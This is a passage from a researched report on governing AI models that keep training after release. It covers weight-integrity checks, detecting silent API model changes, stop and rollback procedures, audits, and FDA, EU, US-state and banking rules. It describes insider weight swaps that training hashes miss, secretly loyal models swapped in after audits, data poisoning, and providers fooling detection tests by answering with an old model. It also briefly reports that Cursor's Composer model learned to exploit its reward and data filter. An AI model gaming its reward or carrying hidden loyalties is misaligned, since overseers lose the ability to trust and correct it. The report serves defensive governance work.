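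Google put the main concepts into an open specification, Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA). SLSA's *Build* Level 0 has no requirements. Level 1 requires a record of how the software was built, which helps with mistakes. At Level 2, a hosted build platform generates and signs the record, which protects against tampering after the build. Level 3 requires that platform to be hardened, which protects against tampering during the build. Version 1.2 also has levels for source code, ranging from keeping a history to continuously enforcing technical controls.

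A training team that writes its own release records has the equivalent of Level 1. The target for an update loop should be Level 3, where the team can use the training platform but not alter it. A company that rents its platform, as Cursor does, would need this assurance from the supplier.

### The gap inside a training cycle

All these checks compare a file with a known hash. Banerjee and Aarne point out that this doesn't work during training, because the weights keep changing and so have no stable reference hash. In a loop like Composer's, the parent and the candidate each have a hash, but for up to five hours between them, no hash can show whether the weights are the ones training should have produced. If an insider replaced the weights halfway through, the platform would hash the replacement as the candidate, and the record would look normal.

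One remedy is to make training runs replicable. If the same parent, data, code and random seeds always produced identical weights, an auditor could repeat a cycle and compare the hashes. For Composer, the auditor could reuse the logged customer interactions and repeat only the training computation. Replaying one of the week's 34 cycles, chosen at random, would add about 3 per cent to the week's training computation. It would have a 50 per cent chance of detecting an insider who tampered with half the cycles, but only a 3 per cent chance of detecting one who tampered with a single cycle.

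Training is not usually replicable, however, and Banerjee and Aarne call for more research on making it so. Rounding differences can change the final weights, and if auditors tolerate small differences, an attacker can hide a change within the tolerance. A replay can detect swapped weights, but it can't show that the recorded training was safe, because it also reproduces the effect of any poisoned data in the record.

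Another remedy is to save a snapshot of every training step, possibly including the weights before and after, the data batch and the random seeds. Banerjee and Aarne expect this to need too much storage. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Saving one copy per five-hour cycle, or about 1,750 copies a year, would take about 3.5 petabytes a year. With 100 steps per cycle, saving a copy at each step would take about 350 petabytes. A partial check that needs less storage is to hash the weights at the end of each step and again at the start of the next. If someone swapped the weights between steps, the two hashes would differ, unless the attacker also controlled the program that computed them.

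Banerjee and Aarne also recommend that several people authorise each production deployment, and that someone independent verify that the deployed model matches an authorised checkpoint. The logs should show who approved the deployment, what tests they ran and how the model should behave. For routine updates, people would authorise the process, and the signing service and servers would verify that each deployed model matches its authorised checkpoint. In their summary, Banerjee and Aarne call all their report's approaches to protecting AI integrity "significantly underdeveloped". They also warn that many of the security measures slow developers down.

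### Forethought's three measures

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) proposes three measures against secret loyalties:

- prevent anyone from swapping the weights or prompt of a widely deployed model;
- audit the trained model, both by testing its behaviour and by examining its internal workings;
- track all the training data in a way that nobody can tamper with.

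The author suspects, but has not established, that frontier companies currently do only the audits. If so, the easiest way to give users a secretly loyal model is probably to swap it in after the audit, and better training methods would not prevent that. Forethought, a research organisation, calls the piece a rough note in which it has less confidence than usual. The author considers swap prevention and audits without data tracking a temporary arrangement at best.

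It also suggests that today's behavioural audits could probably catch a secret loyalty. Lamerton and Roger's results are less encouraging, at least when the loyalty appears only under narrow conditions. Data tracking is especially important for an update loop because new data arrive in every cycle, but only the occasional baseline gets a full audit.

### How customers can tell that a model has changed

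Many customers use a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to the model on another company's servers, where they can't inspect its weights. Providers typically offer pinned versions, whose names are supposed to refer to the same model indefinitely and sometimes include a release date. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) notes that customers rely on this promise but have no practical way to verify it.

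The best-known evidence of changing behaviour is from 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared ChatGPT models from March and June. The share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52 to 10 per cent. Chishti and colleagues say the version didn't change, but Chauvin and colleagues say the researchers explicitly compared different versions. The study shows how much moving from one version to the next could affect a customer's software, but if Chauvin and colleagues are right, it doesn't show that a model pinned to one version changed.

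Newer studies test whether an API still serves the same model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares answers from the API with answers from a trusted copy of the model. If answers from the two sources resemble each other less than answers from the same source do, the models probably differ. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test's median chance of detecting the changes the researchers tried was 77.4 per cent. In summer 2024, 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

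*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that needs only one API response per prompt and ranks it against several responses from the trusted copy. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally likely. Both methods require a trusted copy, so they suit models with published weights. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that Gao and colleagues' test had less than a 20 per cent chance of detecting quantised versions of smaller models. Different serving software could also make identical models look different.

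A customer without a trusted copy can compare the API with its own past behaviour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a method in which software sends the letter "x" and asks for one token, along with the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the software averages several responses and tests whether the averages have shifted by more than chance would explain. The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. However, only 23 per cent of the services tested through OpenRouter, which gives access to many providers, returned the probabilities.

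Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. Of these, 34 affected models with published weights. They found none in OpenAI's 19 services over a combined 6.9 years of observation. This suggests that OpenAI kept its promise on those models, although the true rate could be as high as about 0.4 per service per year. Two providers they contacted would not share details and two didn't reply, so nobody has confirmed most of the changes. Some could have come from new hardware or serving software.

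In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) describe a method that doesn't need the probabilities. They look for short prompts to which a model is almost equally likely to give either of two first tokens. Even a tiny change to the weights can make the model always give the same one. They first sample each prompt 50 times, then check five prompts three times each.

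One prompt isn't enough because, if both tokens are equally likely, its three responses will all be the same in a quarter of checks even when nothing has changed. All five prompts will do this by chance in only (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1 per cent, of checks. Hourly monitoring would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, and averaged $0.52 on the cheaper services in the live trial.

In that trial, eight of 53 services changed persistently within 23 days. One provider's public change log confirmed one case, where requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights went to a different model with 14 billion. The rate, about 2.4 changes per service per year, is almost three times that in the earlier study, but the trial used inexpensive services and a different test, so the higher rate doesn't show that silent changes are becoming more common.

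These tests suit models that are supposed to stay the same. On a product like Composer, they would raise an alarm after almost every update. A customer could compare the alarms with the provider's dated change log and ask about any that don't match. The developer's own evaluators could use the tests to check that the public service behaves like the approved checkpoint, without relying on the hashes that the serving team reports. A dishonest provider could evade the tests by recognising their prompts and answering them with the old model.

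### Gates on the customer's side

A customer mainly wants to know whether its own software still works. In April 2026, Chishti and colleagues proposed that customers set up their own gates. A customer writes a contract that defines acceptable behaviour, then groups its tests by risk and sets a threshold for each group. For a coding assistant, the thresholds might require that more than 95 per cent of database functions pass their tests, that every structured output follows the required format, and that no code contains a security violation. If a group misses its threshold, the gate triggers a review. The customer can then change its prompts or switch to a fallback.

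Chishti and colleagues tried this by hand with 25 prompts on seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. Database and login functions stayed stable across versions, but structured outputs often changed. One database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next. They suspect a silent infrastructure change, but with so few runs it could have been ordinary variation.

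They acknowledge that they chose their limits by intuition. Requiring every output to pass is especially hard when a model's answers vary. A model that follows the format 99 per cent of the time has only a 37 per cent chance of getting 100 outputs right in a row. The customer needs to decide how many failures it can tolerate and have its software catch the rest.

A gate can block an update only if the customer controls when to adopt it. A customer using a pinned version can test the next version before switching, but if the update is silent, the gate can only limit the damage after the change has arrived. A company that sells a frequently updated model should therefore keep an older checkpoint, perhaps the last approved baseline, available for customers who want to test first.

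### Who may stop the loop

Restoring an earlier checkpoint doesn't stop an update loop. If training continues from the bad weights, the next automatic promotion could replace the restored model with a descendant of the bad one within five hours. The stop command therefore has to pause promotion and training as well as restore the old weights. It should also revoke the signatures of the bad checkpoint and all its descendants, which the software can find through the parent entries. Finally, it should set the recent data aside without deleting it.

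Any evaluator, on-call engineer or member of the security team should be able to give the stop command alone. Restarting should need approval from both the release authority and an evaluator who didn't work on the repair, because an engineer under pressure to resume training has a reason to declare the problem solved. Teams should rehearse the stop on the live system to check whether any servers keep running the old copy and whether the outside training platform receives the command.

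Google's emergency procedure lets a developer run code that the system would normally block. The developer has to give a reason, which the system logs with a snapshot of the code. The system also notifies the central security team and the owners of the service. An AI developer could require the same steps whenever someone overrides a stop.

### Why restoring the old weights is not enough

OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update in about 24 hours by restoring the previous version. In a loop like Composer's, however, the bad model's conversations with customers become training data for the next update, so the restored model will learn from them unless engineers also remove them from the queue. If the fault began with the reward code or a filter, the model will also relearn the fault from new data.

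Removing only the conversations that look harmful may not be enough. Banerjee and Aarne describe subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs that appear unrelated to that trait. The effect requires both models to come from the same base model, as a restored checkpoint and its faulty successor do. Nobody has shown this in a live update loop, but it is a good reason to exclude everything the bad checkpoint produced from further training, and to record which checkpoint that was.

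Adding good examples doesn't remove the bad ones either. In *Change-Provenant Supervision*, Salas (2026) studied adapters for a model with 14 billion weights after the rules behind their training data changed. One adapter was trained on the old answers and another on a fully updated set, in which 32 answers were different. Both gave identical outputs on all 80 test inputs, which did not mention the rules, so testing their behaviour this way couldn't reveal which one had used outdated data. A third adapter was trained on the old answers plus corrections, so its training set still contained all 32 outdated answers. Salas's system rejected both this adapter and the first, and accepted only adapters rebuilt without the outdated answers.

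Salas also tested whether records of which data depended on which rules could identify everything that needed replacing. With complete records, the software found all 40 outdated answers across six rule changes. When each change was missing one important link, it found only 34, even though every set of records still looked intact. A separate check of all the remaining data caught the omissions. After a bad update, investigators should likewise recheck all the data they plan to keep, not only the data the records identify.

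This was a small, controlled study by one researcher. The six rule changes were synthetic, and that part of the experiment used simple stand-ins for trained models. Salas doesn't claim that outdated training data made the adapters behave badly.

Replacing only the affected data would be harder in an update loop, because each checkpoint is trained from the one before. If someone discovers a bad update after ten days, about 48 later checkpoints have been built on its weights, and all the data collected from those checkpoints are suspect. The developer would have to return to the last good checkpoint and collect new data, losing ten days of learning. Every cycle that runs before someone notices the fault adds to this loss, which is another reason to compare each candidate with the baseline.

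Other parts of the system have to go back too:

- The training software keeps running averages from earlier updates, which influence the next one. Engineers should restore the averages they saved with the good checkpoint.
- If the bad model became a baseline, the evaluators should return to the previous one and repeat any comparisons that used it.
- Notes and instructions that the model wrote during the bad period may remain in its memory after the weights change.
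- Adapters, quantised copies and other models trained on its answers can carry the fault further. The release records should show where they are.

### Checks an auditor can run

A company can document all these controls and still serve the wrong model. With permission from the release authority, an auditor can try to get unauthorised changes through an isolated copy of the release system, such as unsigned weights, a valid signature attached to a different file, or a reward change that only one person approved. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest planting known malicious examples among the training data to see whether the filters catch them. The auditor must remove any that get through before training begins.

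The exercise should include legitimate changes, because a system that refused everything would otherwise pass. Salas tested 16 damaged packages, with faults such as missing receipts and swapped checkpoints, and six harmless variations, such as records in a different order. The system refused all 16 and accepted all six. But 16 refusals in a row are statistically compatible with a system that misses up to 17 per cent of such packages. Bringing that figure below 5 per cent would require 59 refusals in a row.

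The auditor should also review a random sample of past releases. If 5 per cent of the year's 1,750 updates should not have been approved, a sample of 59 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. For each sampled release, the auditor recomputes the hash from the stored weights, reruns the tests and asks an evaluator to decide whether to approve it without seeing the original decision. These checks can expose poor records as well as poor judgement. When Ghifiardi and Rachman audited their own published work, they could not reproduce one of its main figures because they had not kept the individual answers and the run had started before the recorded version of the code existed.

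Override rates show whether people work around the controls. The auditor should add two figures to the monthly count of emergency changes: the number of failed tests that someone overruled and the number of services that have opted out of the checks. The auditor should also look into it if the tests block very few updates. In the earlier example, the tests should block about 83 of the year's 88 faulty updates. If they blocked none, they might not be running.

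Finally, the auditor should compare the table of powers with the permissions people actually have. The list of permissions should come from the systems, since an organisation chart won't show that an engineer changed teams but kept the old access. It should include contractors, automated accounts and anyone who can grant permissions to others. Ghifiardi and Rachman's plan separates its proposer, operator, evaluator and release owner by identity and storage permissions, not only by convention. An auditor can test that separation by logging in as the proposer and trying to open the evaluator's hidden questions.

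## Meeting legal rules on changes after release

Regulators may ask for the same records as an auditor, because several laws require a company to justify changes to a product it already sells. Product-safety law was traditionally designed for products that stay the same after approval. For AI that keeps learning, regulators in the United States and Europe have reached a similar compromise, a legal form of process approval. If a company describes future changes in advance, it can make them without repeating the approval. The rules differ in who checks the description and in what happens to a change it doesn't cover.

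### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the clearest rules. Normally, a manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised device has to submit it for review again. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get certain changes approved when it first applies to sell the device. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. The current version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan have three parts:

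- a description of the planned modifications;
- the methods for developing, validating and implementing them;
- an assessment of their impact.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make a listed change without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan's methods exactly. It documents the change in its own quality management system, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains. Any other change falls under the FDA's ordinary rules, which usually require a new submission. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, its device may be legally "adulterated" or "misbranded".

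The FDA approves the manufacturer's plan for making updates, and the manufacturer approves each update. The people who write the plan are therefore separate from those who accept it, but the FDA doesn't examine each update before it reaches patients. A manufacturer could fill that gap by naming in the plan an approver from outside the training team.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update made under such a plan to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. Its makers retrained it and tested the new version on patients whose data they had not used for training. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original device, and to do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients.

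Fibresolve is a locked device, meaning that its weights stay fixed in use, and the update replaced one fixed version with another. *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing medical AI that changes, says that devices on the market are "generally locked" after authorisation. Any exceptions are unlikely to include a language model, because the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* counts about 1,450 authorised AI devices, and apparently none of them uses generative AI. Most manufacturers of AI devices don't use change plans, according to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026).

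A loop like Composer's may need repairs that such a plan doesn't cover. Cursor had to change its reward and its data filter when the model learned to exploit them. Under an FDA plan, a repair like that would usually need a new submission unless the manufacturer had listed it beforehand. The plan would have to describe which repairs engineers may make and how they would test them. *AEGIS* also points out that gradual degradation is not a reportable event, so the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture it. The manufacturer would have to look for such degradation itself.

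### What counts as a substantial modification in the EU

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules to high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks it against requirements such as those for data, human oversight and accuracy. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) specifies when the provider must repeat the assessment.

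Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that is "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose the provider assessed it for. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, even if the system stays with its current user.

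The same article makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, at the initial assessment, and included them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the provider should have assessed those changes as well as predicted them.

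The Act doesn't specify how precise the description must be. "The model will improve from user feedback" would cover almost anything, while a list of rewards, data sources and limits on drift would give an assessor something to test. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, argues that learning must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. It also observes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define that assessment. A broad assessment reduces later work, much as a change envelope that covered everything would reduce leakage to zero. Usama and Qadir note that both the EU exception and the FDA's plans presuppose evidence that an update changed only what the developer declared, which a leakage test could help supply.

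CERRE's example of a hiring tool shows how hard it can be to tell a routine change from a substantial one. A retailer's HR department periodically retrains the tool on the latest twelve months of applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but accuracy may shift slightly between demographic groups. In another version, the department lowers the score needed for the shortlist without retraining the tool. CERRE doesn't classify either change as clearly routine or clearly substantial. It wants the Commission to publish lists of examples, as EU guidance already does for medical software. As of June 2026, the Commission had not yet published its guidelines on the subject. CERRE's members include Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in lighter duties, but regulators would benefit from clearer examples too.

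Another of its examples is a hospital where four AI systems pass results to one another. The provider of the first system retrains it under a plan declared in advance, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. Its risk scores now mean something slightly different, so the system that uses them to set alarm thresholds after surgery may work less well. No provider has made a substantial modification, yet patients may be at greater risk. A release authority should therefore ask which other systems use a model's output before it approves an update.

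### Who assesses the change, and from when

Under Article 43, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself for most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including employment and education, without a notified body (an outside organisation authorised to assess products). Biometric systems need a notified body unless the provider has fully applied the official standards, and AI in regulated products follows the procedure for that product. A company whose hiring tool changes substantially may therefore both make the change and assess it.

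Article 17 requires a quality management system that includes procedures for managing modifications and sets out staff responsibilities. A company can comply with the Act without making the approver independent of the training team, so a designer who wants that separation has to write it into those procedures.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations. Suppose a hiring tool favours graduates of certain universities, managers hire from its shortlists, and the tool then trains on the people they hired. Training would treat the tool's earlier preference as evidence of merit. A provider could reduce the effect by having people review some randomly chosen applicants without seeing the tool's scores, and by training on those decisions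 too. The article also requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate, which would cover users who send false feedback.

These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready, according to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

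Systems already lawfully on the market by those dates are exempt from the new duties until their design changes significantly. A model that trains every five hours keeps getting new weights, but it is unclear whether new weights alone count as a significant design change. The provider has an incentive to decide that they don't, so someone outside the product team should make that judgement and record the reasons.

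### General-purpose models

A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, has no single intended purpose and doesn't go through a conformity assessment, so the test for substantial modification has no original assessment to refer to. The Act sets separate duties for providers of these models, and the Commission explained those duties in guidelines in July 2025.

Under the guidelines, a model's life begins with its large pretraining run and includes any later training by the same provider, before or after release. If the provider made a new checkpoint every five hours, the 1,750 checkpoints a year would all legally count as the same model. The provider must keep the technical documentation up to date throughout the model's life.

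Different rules apply to a company that modifies somebody else's model. It becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If each update used 0.01 per cent of the original amount, the company would pass the threshold after 3,334 updates, which would take almost two years at one update every five hours. But it isn't clear that the updates should count as one modification, and if each counts separately, the company would never reach the threshold.

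Computing power is also a poor guide to how much behaviour has changed. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has discussed measuring the change directly, by comparing the old and new models' capabilities or their answers to individual questions, and indirectly, based on how the developer altered the model. Direct comparison is closer to what a release authority needs, and a company that already runs leakage tests would have some of the data.

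Companies that provide the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, have further duties. They can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show compliance. A company that signs the code's safety chapter writes a report on each model and must update it when there are reasonable grounds to think the safety argument no longer holds. Further training, new tools and more computing power at the time of use can all be grounds for an update. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. OpenAI's own rules on updating safety reports follow these terms closely.

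The requirement to finish first works as an approval gate only once someone has decided that the change matters. The Code initially leaves that decision to the company, so a five-hour loop needs an automatic test that can stop a candidate and trigger a new report.

The Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. CERRE finds it unsettled how this applies to A/B tests that send some users to an updated model. Article 60 provides a regulated route for real-world tests of high-risk systems, but general-purpose models seem to have no equivalent. A canary release may therefore not be exempt, even if only a few users receive it.

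### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 requires the developer of a frontier model to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those the developer uses for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model that starts just below the threshold could therefore cross it by training after deployment.

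The law doesn't define "substantially modified". A large developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report, so each company sets its own test. The state can penalise a company that breaks its framework, but a precise test is much easier to enforce than a vague one such as "when warranted by the overall risk". The developer of an update loop could commit to a new report whenever drift from the last reported version passes a set limit.

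New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, where California usually allows 15 days, and it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The shorter deadline matters for a model that is updated often. Composer could go through 14 updates in 72 hours, so investigators would need to know quickly which checkpoint was running when the incident happened. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028. Auditors could compare the company's written test for a substantial modification with the updates it released, and ask why it treated each borderline case as routine.

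None of these provisions requires a state official to approve an update before release. The company decides, publishes and answers for the decision later.

### Models that recalibrate themselves in banks

Banks have long used statistical models to set prices and predict who will repay a loan, and bank regulators have more experience separating the people who build a model from those who check it. The Bank of England's SS1/23, a set of principles for managing the risks of such models, took effect in May 2024. It states that banks should have people independent of a model's development validate it, and it makes a senior manager accountable for the overall framework. This comes closer to separation of duties than anything in the FDA's plans or the AI Act's exception for learning systems.

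SS1/23 also covers models that recalibrate dynamically, meaning they adjust their own parameters as new data arrive. Banks should monitor these adjustments and judge when they amount to a material change. Small adjustments can also add up. A credit model that raised its estimate of a borrower's risk by 2 per cent each month would raise it by about 27 per cent in a year, so the bank has to set a limit on the total change.

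Banks in the United States used to follow SR 11-7, guidance from 2011 that called for "effective challenge" by people with enough independence and influence to force changes. In April 2026, the federal banking agencies replaced it with guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI, so the new guidance has no specific rule for a language model that keeps training. A bank must still manage the risk under its general duties. It could reasonably apply independent validation to such a model, because the reasons for validation don't depend on the kind of model.

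### Four changes to a model updated every five hours

Suppose a company updates one model every five hours and has documented its routine learning in advance. The table shows how the rules might apply to four changes to that model if it were part of a US medical device, a high-risk system in the EU, a general-purpose model with systemic risk, a frontier model in California or New York, or a credit model at a British bank. The entries are interpretations of the rules, and no regulator is publicly known to have ruled on a model updated this way.

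| Change | FDA | EU high-risk system | EU general-purpose model | California and New York | Bank of England |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine reward-driven update | No new submission if it follows the plan exactly | No new assessment if documented in advance; unclear how precisely | Same model; new safety report if the old argument fails | Unclear when small updates become substantial | Monitoring; validation if the total change is material |
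| New reward source | New submission likely unless the plan lists it | Unclear; depends on the effect on compliance | Same model; new safety report if risk changes materially | Unclear; company applies its own test | Validation likely |
| New tool access | New submission likely unless the plan lists it | New assessment likely unless foreseen | Same model; new safety report likely for powerful tools | Unclear whether a tool modifies the model | Review likely, especially for a new use |
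| New base model | New submission very likely | New assessment likely; unclear if the provider planned the swap | New model if it comes from a new pretraining run | New transparency report if it is a new frontier model | Validation as a new model |

The new reward source is the hardest change to classify, because its effect depends on what the model learns from it. CERRE lists training on new human feedback among the changes that can alter a system's risks. A reward based on a thumbs-up button, like the one in the GPT-4o case, would not change the product's purpose or appearance, so a product manager could easily regard it as routine. The company should treat a new source as outside the plan until evaluators have tested a model trained on it.

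Rules about models and rules about systems may treat new tools differently. If an engineer lets the model send email or run programs, the weights and their hash stay the same. The AI Act's high-risk rules cover the whole system, and CERRE's examples of changes that could affect compliance include adding external tools that let a system act more autonomously. SB 53 refers to a modified version of a model, which may not include a model given a new tool. A release record that covers tools as well as weights would work whether or not a new tool counts as a modification.

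CERRE leaves some doubt even about a new base model, which looks like the easy case. If a vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside a hiring tool, how the rules apply depends partly on whether the first assessment anticipated the replacement. A provider might try to document "future versions of the base model" as a planned change. That would stretch the exception for learning a long way, since the new model didn't learn from use and nobody could have assessed it in advance.

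In almost every cell, the company is the first to decide which rule applies. An engineer who can label a change "routine" can often avoid outside review, so the release authority or an evaluator should classify changes, not the training team. Using one classification for all the regimes would also save work. If a change counts as major under any of them, the company can run the full set of tests once and use the results for each regulator.

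### Whether continual learning outruns these rules

Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, argues that continual learning strains both main approaches to regulating AI. Some laws cover models based on the computing power used to train them, and may require developers to test those models before release. If a model gains abilities through use, its original training becomes a less reliable guide to what it can do. An audit might find that a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, but the model might then learn how during months of work in a pharmaceutical laboratory.

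Other proposals focus on the company's policies and conduct instead of individual models. Wilf-Townsend sees other good reasons for this approach, but thinks it could also become less effective if users cause the important changes after release, because good conduct during development won't prevent all of them.

The law doesn't have to treat a model as a finished product, and regulators already approve change in advance. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* presents the plans as an alternative to validation methods that assume a system stays the same. The AI Act's exception similarly allows for change approved in advance, and SB 53 counts a developer's later training towards its threshold.

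Change control plans work well for changes that a company can foresee and control. Cursor could list its rewards, set limits on drift and run every candidate through the same tests. The plans are weaker for the cases that worry Wilf-Townsend most. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* discusses a proposal to add them to EU medical-device law, and warns that they permit only changes a manufacturer can anticipate when it applies. Manufacturers often can't anticipate the changes that innovative AI will need. The approach also hasn't really been tested on continuous learning, since Fibresolve moved from one locked version to another.

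Wilf-Townsend suggests that regulators might control how developers allow their models to change, as a good plan does. He also expects pressure for continuous monitoring, possibly of each user's copy, and warns that this could invade users' privacy. Limits built into the learning process would reduce the need to monitor individual users. If each copy can change only within a range that evaluators have tested, the developer can check the copy's settings without reading the conversations that shaped them.

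### Who is liable when users change a model

Liability is harder to assign, because several parties may have contributed to the change. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that takes effective precautions against racial discrimination in its model. A software company retrains the model for the insurance industry. An insurance agent then uses the product and unintentionally teaches it to discriminate illegally against clients.

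The agent's use caused the fault, but the agent may have had no way to detect it. The developer has the most expertise, but it sold a model that didn't discriminate. The software company chose to adapt a general tool to an industry with known legal risks, and could have tested for those risks. Today the laboratories that create the most capable models also know the most about them, which makes these laboratories a natural target for regulation. But continual learning could give users more control over a model without giving them more knowledge of it.

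Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system can become its provider and take on the provider's duties. That could apply to the software company if it retrained a tool for a high-risk insurance use. Applying it to the agent would be harsh, since the agent only used the product as intended, and the Act is unclear on whether ordinary use can count as a modification. Article 25 also doesn't determine who has to compensate the clients, because it only covers who must comply with the Act.

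Wilf-Townsend sees a strong argument for holding users responsible when they deliberately modify a model to do something illegal, but otherwise leaves open who is responsible. For unintended changes, there is a good case for placing most of the responsibility on whoever decides what the model may learn from its users. In his example, that is probably the software company, unless the developer runs the learning process itself. The company could limit the changes that use can make to the agent, test each copy for discrimination and restore an earlier version. To defend itself, it would need a record of the model it received, its own retraining and every later update, so that a court could see where the discrimination began.
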